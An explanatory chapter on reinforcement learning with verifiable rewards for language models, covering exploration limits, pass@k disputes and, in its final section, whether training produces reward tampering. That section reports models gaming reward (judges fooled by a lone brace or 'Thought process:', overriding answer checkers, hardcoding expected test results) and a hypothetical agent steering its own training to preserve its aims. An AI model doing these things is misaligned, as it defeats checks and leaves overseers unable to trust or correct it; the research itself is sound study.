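A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To train it by reinforcement learning, engineers treat the model as a policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and an attempt ends after N tokens. A program checks the response, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. It gives a reward of 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, and a policy gradient method makes the successful responses more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

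Two problems from earlier sections don't arise here. The learner knows the transitions, because each token extends the text, and no mistake is irreversible, because every attempt starts again from a prompt. But even with only two choices per token and N = 100, there are 2^100 possible responses, or about 10^30. If just one is correct, the task resembles the combination lock with 100 positions, except that the learner never finds out where it went wrong. R-MAX needs at most 100 failures to open the original lock, but here each failure rules out only one response in 10^30.

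The model gives every response a positive probability, so it would eventually write the correct one, but this guarantee is no more useful than it was for the lock. Learning depends on how often the starting model, or base model, already succeeds. If it picks the right token with probability 0.5 each time, it writes the correct response about once in 10^30 attempts. At 0.9 per token it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and at 0.99 more than one time in three. The base model's probability of success plays the role that ergodicity played for Q-learning, because it determines whether the learner ever encounters a correct response to learn from.

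A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 with one success, the success gets a value of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the group gives no signal. If each response succeeds with probability 0.001, a group contains a success with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, so only about one group in 63 gives a signal. If the probability is one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 does.

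### What the base model must already cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make this dependence precise. Their learner maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, a common penalty that limits how far training moves the model. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the best policy under this objective raises the probability of any response relative to the base model, so a large C means poor coverage.

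With rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy multiplies the weight of every correct response by e^(1/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the factor for that prompt is

e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)).

For p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 960, close to 1/p, the average number of responses the base model writes before a correct one. With the same β, the factor can't exceed e^(1/β), about 22,000, even if p is 10^−12. At that p, the penalty is so strong that even the best policy succeeds only about twice in 100 million attempts.

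Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on computation by showing that, in the worst case, every algorithm has to sample on the order of C responses. The learner can need far fewer responses checked, because the verdict on one also gives information about others with similar features. With d features, an earlier algorithm, XPO, needs only on the order of d²/ε² checks, whatever the coverage, but nobody knows whether it can run in polynomial time.

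Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, is efficient in both respects. The number of checks is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε, and the number of sampled responses is polynomial in C and the number of checks. The algorithm uses extra samples from the base model to narrow down what it explores. They also show that changing only the training objective, as XPO does, can't achieve both kinds of efficiency.

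These results assume a linear softmax policy, which multiplies the base model's probability for each response by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. This describes a network in which training changes only the last layer.

### A barrier beyond the base model's reach

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study policy gradient methods directly. Their model chooses each of the N tokens from k options, under three assumptions:

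- The features are fixed, and training changes only the weights of a final linear layer.
- Every prompt has exactly one correct response.
- Some weight vector of length 1 gives each correct token a score at least m higher than any other token, provided that the tokens before it are correct. The number m is the margin, and the features have length at most 1.

Let p be the probability that the base model gives the correct response to a prompt. A variant of policy gradient then reduces the error on such prompts to ε with on the order of

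(1/p + 1/ε) / m²

checks, ignoring logarithms. For m = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and p = 0.001, this is 110,000 checks. If the learner can check only one response per prompt, the terms 1/p and 1/ε multiply instead of adding, and it needs ten million. With p = 10^−12, even the first formula gives 10^14 checks, and for a base model that chooses at random between two tokens 100 times, it gives about 10^32.

The overall error depends on the prompts where the base model does worst. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile at ε as the success probability that the base model fails to exceed on a share ε of the prompts. The number of checks needed for an overall error of ε grows with the inverse of this quantile. If the base model does no better than chance on one prompt in eight, policy gradient can reduce the error to about 1/8 with a moderate number of checks, but reducing it further can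 take on the order of k^N checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other algorithm with the same base model and checker can do much better in the worst case.

Pre-training on more worked examples doesn't easily overcome this barrier. With fewer than about 1/(m²ε) examples, no pre-training method can guarantee that the likelihood quantile at ε exceeds k^(−N), the level of random choice. With somewhat more examples, ordinary supervised training already reaches an error of about ε, so reinforcement learning adds little.

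In a synthetic experiment with N = 128 and k = 32, the prompts fell into 32 clusters. The base model's probability of success was below 10^−12 at the centres of four clusters, and policy gradient made no progress on those four. The learner drew about four million responses in total, so at that probability it almost certainly never saw a correct one.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-8B, a version trained further for reasoning, on 500 maths problems. The trained model was more likely to answer correctly on most problems, but both models had an estimated likelihood of zero on the hardest ones. This is weak evidence for a barrier, because the estimates used only 64 responses per problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all 64 tries about 94% of the time.

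### Rewards for each step

An outcome reward scores the finished response, while a process reward also scores the steps along the way. If a checker confirms each token as the model writes it, the learner can search for the correct tokens one at a time. Finding a response of N tokens, with k options for each, then takes on the order of Nk tries instead of k^N. With two options and 100 tokens, that is about 200 instead of 10^30. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a bound of this kind that only requires the base model to give a reasonable probability to each next token. In their synthetic experiment, process rewards raised the average likelihood on the four centres where outcome rewards had failed. Foster and colleagues also find that, under further assumptions about the features, exploring step by step can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens.

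Such a checker is hard to obtain. The one in the theorem compares every token with the only correct response, so it already contains the answer. In practice, developers would have to train a model to judge the steps, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to do that efficiently. A learned checker also makes mistakes, and training may lead the policy to exploit them for reward.

### The pass@k dispute

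If a model must sometimes succeed in order to learn, training may only make it better at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it solves that problem at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1−p)^k.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by GRPO and similar methods. The maths tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to competition questions. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries, k, rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base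 model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than the trained version. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and visual reasoning.

Training can improve pass@1 while reducing pass@128. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.05, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. Training raises the probability to 0.5 on 80 of the problems and lowers it to 0.0001 on the other 20. Pass@1 rises to 40%, and pass@128 falls to 80%.

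Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits the reasoning ability of a model trained from it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In their experiments, current RLVR methods did not add new kinds of reasoning, but training on a stronger model's responses did.

This conclusion depends on what counts as a new ability. A base model that picks each correct token with probability 0.8 writes a correct 100-token response about twice in ten billion attempts, so no practical pass@k test would find it. If training on easier problems raises that probability to 0.99 on this problem, the model succeeds 37% of the time. Training has only made an existing response more likely, but the ability is new to any user. The worst-case theorems don't rule out such transfer, because they only allow for the possibility that learning one prompt doesn't help with another. Pass@k with a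 few hundred tries shows whether such transfer has happened on the benchmark problems, but it can't show that transfer is impossible.

### Lucky guesses

With many tries, a model can also get the right answer by guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. A program that picks one of the 30 at random would have a pass@128 of 98.7%.

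They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ, and write it as G(τ). They show that

pass@k = ∫ k(1−τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ,

where τ runs from 0 to 1. Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ. At k = 128, half the weight lies on values of τ below 0.0054, so the measure mostly counts problems that the model solves very rarely.

The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths tasks from the OMEGA benchmark that differ from the training problems. KL-Cov is a variant that limits how fast the model loses randomness. Figures are percentages averaged over five tasks.

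| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

These are large gains in reliability, but they don't refute Yue and colleagues. If training raises the probability of solving a problem from 0.01 to 0.3, Cover@0.2 counts the problem as newly solved, although the model could already solve it occasionally. Guessing also can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. A program has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. The samples from the AIME 2024 competition were tiny, and the base model had valid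 reasoning for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six.

### Why training can lose solutions

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the loss to group size. Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are correct, and 1% of all responses use a rare correct method. A group of eight then has a 92% chance of containing both right and wrong responses but none that uses the rare method. In that case, the update raises the probability of the common solutions, which can lower the probability of the rare method because probabilities add up to 1.

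This risk is highest for groups of medium size. With groups of two, it is only 49%, because in half of the groups the responses are both right or both wrong, and these groups don't change the model. With groups of 512, it is 0.6%, because nearly every group includes the rare method. Large groups take a lot of computation, so Plyusov and colleagues instead reduce the weight of groups in which most responses are correct. With groups of eight on Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average pass@256 on maths benchmarks from 64.1% to 70.3%.

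Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most training steps can't improve pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 responses is correct. If one response in eight to a problem is correct, the model's success probability is probably around 1/8, so pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates can only concentrate the model on fewer solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problem set, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

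The argument is somewhat too strong, since a single success can also be luck. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.001, a group of eight responses will occasionally include a correct one, yet pass@256 is only 23%, which leaves much room for improvement. But the measured decline shows that the later passes did more harm than good on this measure.

### New abilities from hard problems and longer training

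The average can also fall while a model learns to solve new problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) finds that a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and gained 5.4%. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model never solved in 256 tries became solvable early in training, although more went from solvable to unsolvable. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their checker returns −1 for a wrong answer, so even a group of wrong answers can produce an update, which makes those answers less likely.

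But a base model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If its true success probability is 0.002, there is a 60% chance that all 256 tries fail, and a second set of 256 would contain at least one success 40% of the time. Some apparently new abilities may therefore be sampling noise. The gain in pass@256 may also come partly from more varied responses rather than new reasoning.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, compared easy and hard MATH problems for training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They removed problems that remained unsolved even after training, then sorted the rest by how often the model solved them. The table shows pass@128 in percent after 512 steps.

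| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss, but the gains over the base model are small, and on MATH-500 the difference is a single problem. Continuing to 2,048 steps lowered pass@128 overall but kept raising it on the problems that the base model had never solved. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting easier ones.

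Nguyen and colleagues use forgetting to explain why other researchers report new abilities after longer training. By their account, *ProRL* (2025) found that prolonged training widened coverage on synthetic reasoning tasks, and *RL Grokking Recipe* (2026) found new strategies on extremely hard ones. A base model that solves almost none of the test problems has little to forget, so any newly solved problem raises the average. On familiar maths benchmarks, forgetting can outweigh such gains. This explanation fits both sets of results, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test it on the tasks on which the other researchers reported success.

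They also measured how much training changes a model internally. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, a linear approximation around the starting weights gave nearly the same predictions as the trained model, with Kullback–Leibler divergences of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained on worked examples, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The theorems' assumption of fixed features therefore describes real training better than one might expect, at least for runs of this length.

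### Exploration bonuses

None of these training runs gave the model a reason to try something new. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, add a bonus like the ones for linear MDPs. Their method, RepExp, averages the model's last-layer internal activations over a response to get a feature vector h. The bonus is proportional to

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h,

where Σ is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of hhᵀ over all responses in the group. If n responses have the same feature vector of length 1 and all the others are perpendicular to it, each of the n gets a bonus proportional to 1/(λ + n). With λ = 1, a response unlike any other gets 0.5 and each of eight identical ones gets 0.11. A group in which every response fails now gives a signal, because the bonuses differ.

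With Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct on AIME 2024, RepExp needed 80 tries to match the score that GRPO reached in 256. It also kept pass@k from falling below the base model's at large k. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, but RepExp also needed several times fewer tries than GRPO on two larger benchmarks. RepExp's responses were less likely under the base model than GRPO's were, which suggests that it did more than reinforce responses that were already likely.

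In separate tests without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to choose a varied set of responses to check. For strong models, this usually reduced the number of responses that had to be checked to find a correct one, but the weakest models did no better or did worse. The bonus measures difference using the model's own representations, so with a weak model it may favor responses that differ in ways that don't matter.

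RepExp resembles R-MAX only loosely. It compares responses only within the current group instead of counting tries throughout training, and it can reward a new idea only after the model happens to write it. It has not been proved efficient in training, and it still depends on the base model's coverage.

A simpler approach is to reward randomness with an entropy bonus. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that performance collapsed sooner with this bonus than with GRPO alone. GRPO suppresses the occasional use of words such as "wait" and "however", which often start a new line of reasoning. The bonus didn't fix this and made the model choose irrelevant words more often. Their method protects an unlikely token from being trained away only if its probability isn't negligible compared with the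 most likely token's. It averaged 60.17% on five maths benchmarks with Qwen3-14B-Base, 2.66 percentage points above the best earlier method, and training remained stable for 3,000 steps on Qwen2.5-32B. These results show that exploration can last longer, but average scores don't show that the model learned to solve problems outside its base model's reach.

### From small open models to frontier models

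The language models in these experiments have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most belong to the Qwen family. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on a frontier model unless its developer also gives access to the base model. The percentages above are therefore weak evidence about the most capable systems, which may differ in their base models, training problems and amount of training. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that larger-scale training and interaction over several turns might lead to new reasoning.

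The tasks are also narrow, mostly maths problems with short answers. Dragoi and colleagues warn that popular benchmarks may have leaked into the models' pre-training data. A base model that had already seen a problem would be more likely to solve it given many tries, which would make reinforcement learning look less useful than it is on unfamiliar problems.

Models of any size need an occasional success to learn from an outcome reward. If a developer samples a million responses per problem, the model can learn from problems it solves about once in a million attempts, while with 16 samples it mostly can't. A stronger base model also solves more problems at least occasionally. But when every attempt at a problem fails, the outcome reward still gives no direct information about how to solve it.

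*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model can no longer solve, as well as the final score. If developers also listed the problems gained, with enough tries per problem to rule out luck, they could tell whether a frontier model had learned to solve problems that its base model practically never could.

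## The dispute over whether training must find reward tampering

Whether training can reach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows also matters when the behaviour is harmful. An agent tampers with its reward if it takes control of the signal it learns from, for example by rewriting the program that scores its work. One argument about advanced AI concludes that training will produce systems that do this. It needs three premises:

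1. Reinforcement learners converge to the policy that collects the most reward.
2. The policy that collects the most reward takes control of the reward signal.
3. Developers will train advanced systems long enough for this convergence to happen.

The third is easy to overlook, because the convergence theorems are about the limit and hold however long it takes.

### A panel in room C

Suppose room C, where the robot earns 1 per step, also contains a panel with two keys. Ten correct presses in a row earn nothing themselves but raise the reward to 100 per step forever. Any other action resets the panel. At γ = 0.9, entering the code is worth 0.9^10 × 1,000, or about 349, while staying in C is worth 10.

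A Q-learner that keeps trying every action will enter the code with probability 1, just as it fell into the pit, so the first two premises are true in this corridor. But the robot now has four actions, so with ε = 0.1 it takes any particular non-greedy action with probability 0.025. Making ten correct presses in a row would take about 10^16 steps, or more than 300 million years at one step per second.

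The second premise also depends on how much the agent can gain by tampering. If the panel can only set the reward to 1, entering the code is worth about 3.5, and a robot that already earns 1 per step should not enter it. Likewise, a language model that gets at most 1 per response gains nothing by tampering on problems it always solves, but it can gain on problems it fails. In a simulated board game, no sequence of moves can tamper with the computer that keeps score, so the best policy is to play well.

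No advanced system meets the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem. The convergence result for REINFORCE in bandits comes closer to applying. It would cover a response that tampers with the reward if every possible response to a prompt were a separate action with its own parameter and no two had the same mean reward, but a language model shares its parameters among all responses.

### Turner's reply

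In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner rejected the argument, saying that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. He later clarified that he meant policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't plan with a model of the environment. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose an operator rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. But if the robot has never acted on a thought about the button, training can't have strengthened such a thought.

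Turner illustrates the convergence theorems with a drug that is extremely rewarding but only available on the other side of the world. If the theorems applied, the drug's value would spread backwards from state to state until the learner set off to get it. He argues that real agents don't explore that thoroughly, because an agent that tried everything would soon die. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about agents that do explore everything in their theorem on destruction. In a later discussion, Turner added that a language model will never try every sequence of tokens even once, and that an advanced agent might set its own learning rate to zero, which would violate the condition on step sizes.

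He also rejects the looser argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward and so produces agents that want reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care mainly about fitness. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

Turner is right that the theorems don't apply to such agents. They therefore don't prove that training must find tampering, but training could still find it, since many learners do well without meeting the theorems' conditions. A participant in the later discussion objected that nobody would use reinforcement learning if agents didn't usually end up where the designer had put the reward. Turner replied that an agent can reliably reach a place without caring about the reward there. This is true, but an agent that tampers out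 of habit can do as much damage as one that wants reward.

The drug example also has a weakness. Turner describes value iteration, which computes values from known transition probabilities and doesn't explore. An agent that already knows where the drug is and what it does could plan the trip without having tried the drug, so limits on exploration don't protect against such an agent.

In 2025 Turner added a note that weakens his original reply as it applies to language models. He wrote that in 2022 he hadn't understood that pretraining would let a model have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning. He now says that training on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts, but that whether it does is an empirical question. A pretrained model has read about reward signals and how programs have exploited them, so it can know about reward tampering before it has ever tried it.

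### Planning to tamper without having tried it

The writer Gwern objects that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of algorithms. A model-based learner predicts the results of its actions and can plan to do something it has never done. In the corridor, R-MAX would enter the code after at most 30 wrong actions at the panel, if it can see how much of the code it has entered. A planner that already knows the code can compare 349 with 10 and enter the code without any wrong actions.

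Much of their disagreement concerns AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. Gwern says it optimises reward, because a long enough search corrects any errors in the neural network that evaluates positions. He points out that such programs, when ahead, give up territory or pieces if this makes winning more certain, since their reward depends only on winning. Turner agrees that an agent optimises reward if it searches directly for reward, as AIXI does. But he thinks AlphaZero relies so heavily on its learned evaluations that the whole system may be optimising something that was only correlated with reward in training.

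Gwern's claim about long searches is itself guaranteed only in the limit, and no computer can search the whole game tree of Go. AlphaZero is also weak evidence about tampering, since its search covers only legal moves. But Gwern's main point holds for an agent whose model of the world includes its own reward signal. He extends it to language models, which learn in pretraining to imitate people who plan, and expects them to optimise reward if they are capable enough. Another participant replied that people plan too, but that he would refuse to leave his family for a machine that gave him pleasant experiences.

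Another critic argued that training can also favour frequent, undramatic forms of tampering. If an agent understands its situation, choosing whatever will be rewarded earns at least slightly more than doing the task whenever the two differ. Human raters, for example, might prefer a flattering answer to a correct one in many episodes. Training would then reward attention to the raters throughout, so the agent wouldn't need to stumble on one distant exploit. Incomplete exploration would protect the intended aim only if reward matched the task almost perfectly in the situations the agent met.

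### Avoiding an experience on purpose

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, thinks incomplete exploration can matter more than this. Suppose reward matches task completion early in an agent's training, and the agent comes to want to complete the task. If it later understands how training works, it can foresee that some experiences would change its aim, and it may avoid them, as a person may avoid ever trying an addictive drug. Byrnes's agent knows about the panel and deliberately doesn't touch it, so the theorem's condition of infinitely many tries isn't met. The agent's ability to plan helps preserve its aims.

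Byrnes doesn't offer this as a safety proposal. The agent might protect its aims before they match what its designers want. The argument also requires the agent to have some control over its own experience. In language-model training, developers choose the prompts, so the model can influence only how likely each response is. But it could still make an exploit very unlikely. If each response had a one in a billion chance of containing the exploit, a run of 76,800 responses would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of including it.

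Whether an agent would avoid the exploit depends on how training changes it. If each experience strengthens the motives that led to it, avoiding the exploit protects the agent's aims. But if training favours whole policies by their total reward, an agent acting to preserve its aims may use the exploit to collect as much reward as it can, so that training leaves it unchanged.

### What experiments have found

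In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how likely a language model was to produce exploits before training began. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems, using a second language model as the judge. Some judges accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting model, about one in 9,200, matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind.

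Three control runs that started near this low rate showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues then planted the patterns in the data for a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They predicted which one would spread first from its exposure,

responses per step × probability of the pattern × probability that the judge accepts it.

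If the model writes a pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, the pattern's exposure at 256 responses per step is about 5 rewards per step. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

This happened in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. In all of those 12 hard-problem runs, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. On hard problems, an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group, so GRPO strengthens it about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems.

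In these runs, every pattern that spread had an exposure of at least 1.92. Without planting, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns would have been below 0.03, even if the judge had accepted every one. But the runs lasted only 300 steps, and each pattern that spread had first collected at least 234 rewards. Collecting that many at an exposure of 0.028 would take about 8,400 steps, so the control runs don't show that longer training would be safe.

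The non-profit research group EleutherAI makes a similar point about rates in its work on indicators of reward hacking. If an exploit is so rare that an entire training run is unlikely to contain even one example, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that exploits its reward. But such low rates are hard to measure, partly because a model can carry out the same exploit with many different texts.

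Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems with two kinds of loophole. They measured how long it took until at least half of the responses in a training step exploited a loophole. Policies that exploited loopholes more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The time also varied between repeated runs of the same training recipe, and changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem.

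This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who mostly compared patterns competing within one run, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting policies and recipes. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how often the model gives correct, exploiting and other responses to each problem. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median time for eight new recipes of the larger model with an error of 11.3%. When they used the simulator to choose the order of problems, they could train 96.6% longer before exploitation became dominant. The recipe can therefore delay exploitation considerably, even when the loophole remains.

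Learning one exploit can also lead a model to use another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could override the program that checked their answers, a small-scale form of reward tampering. According to Lyu and colleagues, exploits in about 1% of the fine-tuning data were enough for the behaviour to reappear in reinforcement learning. The trained models were then tested on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Between 5% and 40% of their solutions that passed the visible tests showed signs of a different exploit, writing the expected test results directly into the code.

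How far exploits transfer seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of these kinds, Qwen models used new kinds much more often, but only when explicitly asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

### Finding an exploit and finding the best one

These experiments support the claim that training amplifies exploits the model already produces sometimes. The original argument depends on a much stronger claim, that training must find the policy with the highest reward. Lyu and colleagues' runs show that the first claim can hold when the second fails. In four runs, they planted two patterns, and the one the judge accepted less often was more common at first. The more common pattern spread first in all four. In three, the other pattern later replaced it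 because the judge accepted it more often. In the fourth, the judge would have accepted the rarer pattern 90% of the time, against 61% for the common one, but the model had stopped writing it, and training stayed with the worse exploit for the rest of the run.

If each step towards an exploit earns some reward, training can reach it even when the starting model would almost never produce it, as in the combination lock with a reward for every right action. *Countdown-Code* shows that one exploit can make others more likely, but it doesn't show that a series of exploits leads to control over the whole training process.

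A capable model might also not need intermediate rewards. If it understands how its answers are scored, it may write a complete exploit on one of its first attempts, and training can then reinforce the exploit. The probability that such a model tampers depends on what it knows and is inclined to do, so estimates based on random key presses can be far too low. Turner observes that models caught exploiting tests generally reason about passing the tests and don't mention wanting reward. Another participant thought there were too few examples to settle what the models want.

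Before training a model, developers can measure how often it produces known exploits, as Lyu and colleagues did. But they tested a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, using detectors for 14 known patterns, and they warn that larger models may find exploits outside that list.
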